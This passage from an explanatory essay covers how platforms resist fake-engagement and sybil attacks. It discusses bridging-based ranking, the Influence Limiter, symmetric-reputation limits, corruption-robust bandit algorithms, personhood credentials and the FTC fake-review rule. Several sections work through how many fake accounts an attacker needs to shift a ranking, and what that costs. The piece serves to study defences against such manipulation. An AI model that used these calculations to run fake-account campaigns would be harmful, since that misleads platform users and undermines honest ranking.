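Honest AI raters would be a problem too. Bridging treats past disagreement as a sign that two raters judge independently. Suppose twenty accounts run the same language model, ten with instructions to take a conservative view and ten a liberal one. The two groups would disagree about many political notes, so they would get factors on opposite sides. If the model has learned a false claim about a vaccine, all twenty would approve a note that repeats it. In the worked example, such a note would score 0.46, even though the approvals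 all reflect one model's error.

### Ranking a whole feed by agreement

Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn argued in 2023 for using bridging far more widely, including in the recommenders behind social media feeds. Wojcik and colleagues mention a smaller precedent, Polis, a tool for public consultations that sorts participants into groups by opinion and highlights statements that all the groups support. The live test on Twitter measured how people respond to a note beneath a post, so we can infer little from it about how they would respond to a feed built on bridging.

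A simple version would score each post by its like rate on the side that likes it least. A post liked by 8% of one side and nobody on the other would score 0, and a post liked by 3% of each side would score 3%. Pleasing only one side would no longer raise a post's score, so an attacker whose fake accounts all belong to that side would gain nothing.

Fake likes would matter most in the group that likes the post least. If 1,000 people on the hostile side have seen the first post without liking it, 32 fake accounts on that side would lift its score to 3.1% and put it ahead. Fake accounts might also find it easy to establish themselves on one side. The automated TikTok accounts described earlier established a recognizable taste within about 140 videos, without a verified phone number for each account. Note raters all answer the same question, but people like posts for many reasons, so a post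 that both sides enjoy mocking could pass for common ground.

A more basic objection is that agreement across groups doesn't guarantee truth or quality. Both sides can share a mistake, or one side can reject an accurate correction. Evidence from Community Notes suggests that rejecting accurate corrections is the more common problem. In one study, medical professionals judged 98% of the published notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. In another, 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it. Only 5.7% of human-written notes about politics were shown publicly, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes.

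Such caution makes sense for a correction that X will place under someone else's post. If X wrongly leaves out a note, the post stays as it was. A feed that applied the same standard would bury minority complaints that the majority resents, along with many harmless posts that only a small group, such as birdwatchers, enjoys. A platform could limit the damage by applying bridging only to political posts, but it would then have to decide which posts are political, and seeders would try to keep theirs out of that category.

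## Limits on how much unproven accounts can move a ranking

Community Notes gives every qualified rater about the same influence on a note's score, so an operator can get ten accounts qualified and use them all with full influence on one note. A platform could instead give each new account almost no influence and let it earn more by being right. This would let the platform calculate in advance how much harm a given number of fake accounts could do.

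### Earning influence

Resnick and Sami introduced one such algorithm, the Influence Limiter, in 2007 and describe it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). It protects the predictions that a recommender makes for one person, called the target, or for a group whose members all get the same recommendations. Unlike many other defenses, it doesn't try to recognize sybil accounts, which are accounts that one actor controls and presents as separate people. Its guarantee holds however few of the raters are honest.

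Each rater has a reputation with the target, which starts close to zero. The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. The recommender predicts how likely the target is to enjoy an item.
2. When someone rates the item, the recommender calculates what it would predict if it trusted that rating fully.
3. It moves its prediction only part of the way there. A rater with a reputation of 0.1 moves it a tenth of the way, and one with a reputation of 1 or more moves it all the way.
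4. If the target later rates the item, the rater's reputation rises if the trusted prediction was more accurate than the old one, and falls if it was less accurate.

With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the last step is

change in reputation = reputation × (old error − trusted error)

Suppose every account starts with a reputation of 0.001, and the recommender predicts a 50% chance that the target user will like a dull video. A fake account praises the video. If the recommender fully trusted the account, its prediction would rise to 90%, but because the account's reputation is so low, the prediction rises only to 50.04%. The target dislikes the video, so the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 for the original prediction and would have been 0.9² = 0.81 for the fully trusted one. The account loses its reputation times the difference, 0.001 × 0.56 = 0.00056, which is more than half its reputation.

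A thousand such accounts acting together can visibly distort the ranking, but only briefly. The table shows what happens if they all praise the same dull video, then move on to another.

| Dull video | Prediction before the fakes | Prediction after the fakes | Combined reputation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 75% | 0.61 |
| Second | 50% | 68% | 0.34 |
| Third | 50% | 62% | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 50% | 56% | 0.08 |

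Over the four videos, the fake accounts add about 0.73 to the recommender's total squared error. They can never add more than 1, however many videos they praise, because their combined starting reputation is 1. Any damage an account does is deducted from its reputation, which it can increase only by improving predictions. Without this limit, a single fake account would add 0.56 to the error per dull video indefinitely.

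Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with n fake identities can add no more than c to its total error. The Influence Limiter gives each account a starting allowance of c/n, which is 1/1,000 in the example. An attacker can also build a reputation by rating honestly for months and then use that reputation to mislead the system, but by then the honest ratings have improved the predictions by at least as much as the attacker can worsen them. This protects better than weighting raters by their record alone, but the total counts all errors equally, so an attacker could earn enough reputation from good ratings of 50 cat videos to promote a fraudulent investment once.

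The guarantee also doesn't cover fakes that do their damage through the training data. The algorithm holds a rater accountable only for the immediate change in a prediction, not for how the rating changes what the recommender infers from later ratings. Resnick and Sami note that attackers could exploit this because they can work out in advance how a well-known recommender will respond. The guarantee assumes honest feedback from the target, so it can fail if the target is a group with some fake members, who can confirm one another's ratings.

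### The price for honest raters

An honest new rater also starts with a reputation of 0.001. Suppose their ratings would raise predictions from 50% to 90%, and the target enjoys nine in ten of the items. Each success multiplies the rater's reputation by 1.24, and each failure by 0.44. The rater needs about 62 items to reach full influence, and the recommender discards most of their input until then.

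For the same protection against a million fakes, the platform must start each account at one millionth, and the honest rater needs about 124 items, only twice as many as with a thousand fakes. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c.

Their 2008 follow-up proved that every recommender with this protection must lose about that much in the worst case. The proof relies on fake accounts that rate at random. Among a thousand accounts that guess whether someone will like an item, about one will be right 10 times in a row, and among a million, about one will be right 20 times in a row. A recommender that might face a million fakes therefore cannot trust a record of 10 correct ratings, even though most people with such a record may be honest. If the number of fakes has no limit, no record is long enough, and the recommender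 has to ignore everyone.

A rater builds a reputation with a target only through items that both have rated, and two strangers on a large video app may never have 62 videos in common. Resnick and Sami left open how to combine evidence from many targets safely. Until a platform solves that problem, most of its honest users would remain unproven to one another.

### What equal treatment of accounts rules out

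Counting likes treats every account alike from the start. Such a system is symmetric, meaning that nobody's reputation would change if the accounts merely swapped names. As Traupman summarizes a 2005 result by Cheng and Friedman, any system with symmetric reputation is theoretically vulnerable to sybil attacks.

Suppose a forum has 50 members who vote on one another's posts, and Maria has the highest score. An attacker opens 50 accounts and has them vote on one another's posts in the same pattern as the members, with one account in Maria's place. The two groups differ only in their names, so a symmetric rule, which ignores names, must give that account the same score as Maria. Weighting each vote by the voter's own score doesn't help, because the fake voters have the same scores as the real ones.

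A total like count is the simplest symmetric rule, so its only protection is the difficulty of opening accounts. The core of Community Notes also depends on that difficulty, and X's requirement of a phone number for each account does much to limit how many duplicate accounts an operator can make.

A platform can avoid this result by starting from accounts it has some reason to trust. The Influence Limiter starts from the target's own ratings, X's 2023 rule started from people in the viewer's network, and the new Digg starts from 1,000 people it selected.

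*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that trusted starting points are not always enough. It studies networks whose members do work for one another, such as sharing files. One known method scores an account by how much credit could flow to it along the links from a trusted member. No sybil can score higher than its owner, so the method meets Cheng and Friedman's standard. But every sybil can still earn a score, so the attacker's total, which is what matters for votes, can grow without limit. If the owner's score is 5 and each of 100 sybils matches it, the sybils' combined score is 500.

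Stannat and colleagues therefore ask for a limit on the ratio of an attacker's gains to their real contributions. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes had published a proof suggesting that no reasonable system could achieve this. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof fails under stricter definitions of cost and profit, and Seuken and Parkes agreed.

Rules that start from trusted accounts disadvantage honest people who join as a group. If 500 speakers of a small language join a platform and mostly follow one another, their links look like those of a group of sybils. Their votes count for little until someone the platform already trusts connects with them.

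### Learning despite a burst of fakes

Other methods protect a ranking without judging accounts. A recommender has to choose between showing the item that looks best so far and trying others that might be better. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. The standard solutions try every option for a while, then drop the ones that look worse. A little fake engagement during the trial can make them drop the best option permanently, as *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) points out.

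Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give fake reviews and click fraud as examples of corruption. A bot can search repeatedly for terms that bring up a rival's ad and never click on it, making the ad look unpopular. Their solution runs several copies of the learning algorithm. The fast copies get most of the traffic and decide early. The slow copies each get a small random share of the traffic, and when a slow copy drops an option, the fast ones must drop it too.

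A simplified version has two copies and the earlier items A and B, which real viewers like 10% and 5% of the time. A seeder sends 150 fake accounts that each view and like B. Each copy decides after 1,600 views of each item, and the slow copy gets one in every 16 views.

| | Fakes it receives | B's measured like rate | Item it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast copy | About 141 | 13% | A |
| Slow copy | About 9 | 5.6% | B |

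The slow copy collects its 1,600 views over a much longer period. Because the number of fakes is fixed while real views keep coming, a single burst is a much smaller share of those views. When the slow copy drops B, the platform returns to A.

The damage is limited but not small. The slow copy needs about 51,000 views to finish the correction. Until then, the platform mostly shows B and loses about 2,200 real likes, or 15 for every fake one. Many posts never get 51,000 views, so the correction would come too late for them.

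Lykouris and colleagues measure an attack by the total change it makes to the recorded results, where one fake like counts for at most 1. They prove that the loss under their method grows in proportion to this total, and that the platform doesn't need to know the total in advance. They also prove that no algorithm that learns quickly from honest data can do fundamentally better. Such an algorithm rarely checks the options that look worse, so an attacker who spoils the early checks can hide the best option for a long time.

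A seeder who keeps sending fake responses keeps causing harm. If 1% of responses are fake every day, the total number of fakes grows without limit, and the loss can too.

The 2019 paper removed a term from the earlier guarantee that allowed fakes to do more harm when the options were close in quality. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the method to ranked lists that people read from the top until something attracts them, which is closer to search results or a feed. According to its literature review, it is the first paper to do so.

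These methods count honest new users' likes in full from the first day. They can also help a new item recover after a rival has pushed it down with fake views without likes, because the slow copies keep testing the item after the fast ones have dropped it.

### One account per person

The Influence Limiter has to be strict with newcomers because an attacker may own a thousand accounts. If a platform could be sure that no attacker had more than ten accounts, it could start everyone at 0.1 instead of 0.001 and keep the same total protection. The honest rater in the example would then reach full influence after about 21 items instead of 62.

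Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (*Personhood credentials*, 2024) propose a way to limit how many accounts each person can have without identifying anyone. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one. A website can check the credential using cryptography that reveals nothing else about the holder. The holder gets a different pseudonym on each site, and neither the issuer nor the sites can connect these pseudonyms, even if they work together.

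The scheme relies on the fact that AI systems cannot appear in person or break strong cryptography. A state could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single one holds too much power. But if five issuers don't coordinate, one person might collect five credentials.

Most existing checks are weaker or more intrusive. Adler and colleagues list phone numbers, paid subscriptions, puzzles meant to stop bots, and selfies with an ID. They argue that such checks often fail against capable AI, exclude some people or invade privacy. A phone number, which Community Notes requires, costs an attacker little. X's paid checkmark excludes honest people who can't afford it, while a seeder can treat it as a business expense. An ID check limits accounts better but reveals users' identities to the platform. Adler and colleagues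 fear that platforms overwhelmed by bots will widely adopt such checks, and mention a Chinese proposal to connect online activity with legal identities.

Personhood credentials also have drawbacks. Adler and colleagues name equal access, free expression, the power of issuers and resistance to attack as areas that need care. People who lack identity documents or live far from an issuing office could lose access to any site that requires a credential. A site can also use the credential to keep banned users from returning, which helps against seeders but also prevents a newcomer banned by mistake from starting again.

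A credential proves that a person is behind an account, but not that the person saw or liked anything. Real people can rent out their accounts or let AI agents use them. In the earlier example of random exploration, a seeder needed 56,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. At the price NATO's researchers found for fake Instagram accounts, those would cost under $600. Renting them from verified people at, say, $10 each would cost $560,000, and about one user in 18 would have to agree.

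These limits would stop most sellers of fake engagement but not everyone. Georgescu's paid promoters on TikTok and the Telegram subscribers who voted down a Community Note could all have held valid credentials.

Delegation is harder to classify than renting. A person who asks an AI agent to like posts for them still has only one vote, and nobody has cheated. But when many people do this, their votes may reflect one model's judgment, as with shopping agents.

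### Banning the trade

Governments can also act against the people who sell and buy fake engagement. In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized a rule on reviews and testimonials, which took full effect that October. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) reproduces the rule, which bans businesses from creating, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. The rule covers star ratings even without text.

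One section bans selling or buying "fake indicators of social media influence" when the seller or buyer knew or should have known they were fake. These indicators include followers, views, plays, likes, shares and comments from bots, hijacked accounts or accounts without a real person behind them. The ban applies to sellers only if the indicators can misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose, and to buyers only if the indicators actually do so. It probably covers a musician who buys plays to win a record deal, but may not cover a campaign that buys likes for a candidate.

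The definition also includes indicators that don't reflect a real person's activities, opinions or experiences. Likes that an AI agent gives from a rented account seem to fall under it. Likes that a real person gives for money are less clear, because the activity is real even if the opinion isn't.

The rule does not require platforms to detect fakes or change their rankings, and a website that merely hosts customers' reviews does not break the ban on fake reviews. Its effect therefore depends on how often the FTC acts against sellers and buyers. In December 2025, the agency sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. This was the first coordinated action under the rule, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's summary. The letters gave the companies five business days to reply with a plan and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but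 they were not findings of guilt and carried no fines. The example in the template letter is paying employees for five-star reviews from friends and family, not buying likes.

The FTC has also pulled back in one case. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that the agency reopened its settlement with Rytr, whose AI tools included one for writing customer reviews, and canceled the order on its own initiative, which the firm calls exceptionally rare.

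Newsroom America reports two larger cases that followed in 2026. In October, a court halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation after the FTC accused it of making false promises to sextortion victims and using deceptive reviews. In November, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that included suppressing negative reviews. Reviews were only part of each case, and neither report mentions bought likes or followers.

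Whether the rule deters seeders depends mostly on their odds of being fined. NATO's researchers paid about $23 per order of fake engagement. If the FTC caught one such order in 1,000 and won the maximum penalty each time, the average fine would be about $53 per order. That would more than triple the cost of buying, but a seller who expects hundreds of dollars in extra sales would still make money. The odds of being fined are lower still for the many sellers outside the United States.

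Under the rule, a new shop can still ask all its customers for reviews. KJK notes that it can also offer a discount in return, as long as the discount doesn't depend on praise. But a new business often gets its first reviews from the owner's relatives. If the owner asks for those reviews, the relatives must disclose the connection, so an inexperienced owner may break the rule without meaning to deceive anyone.
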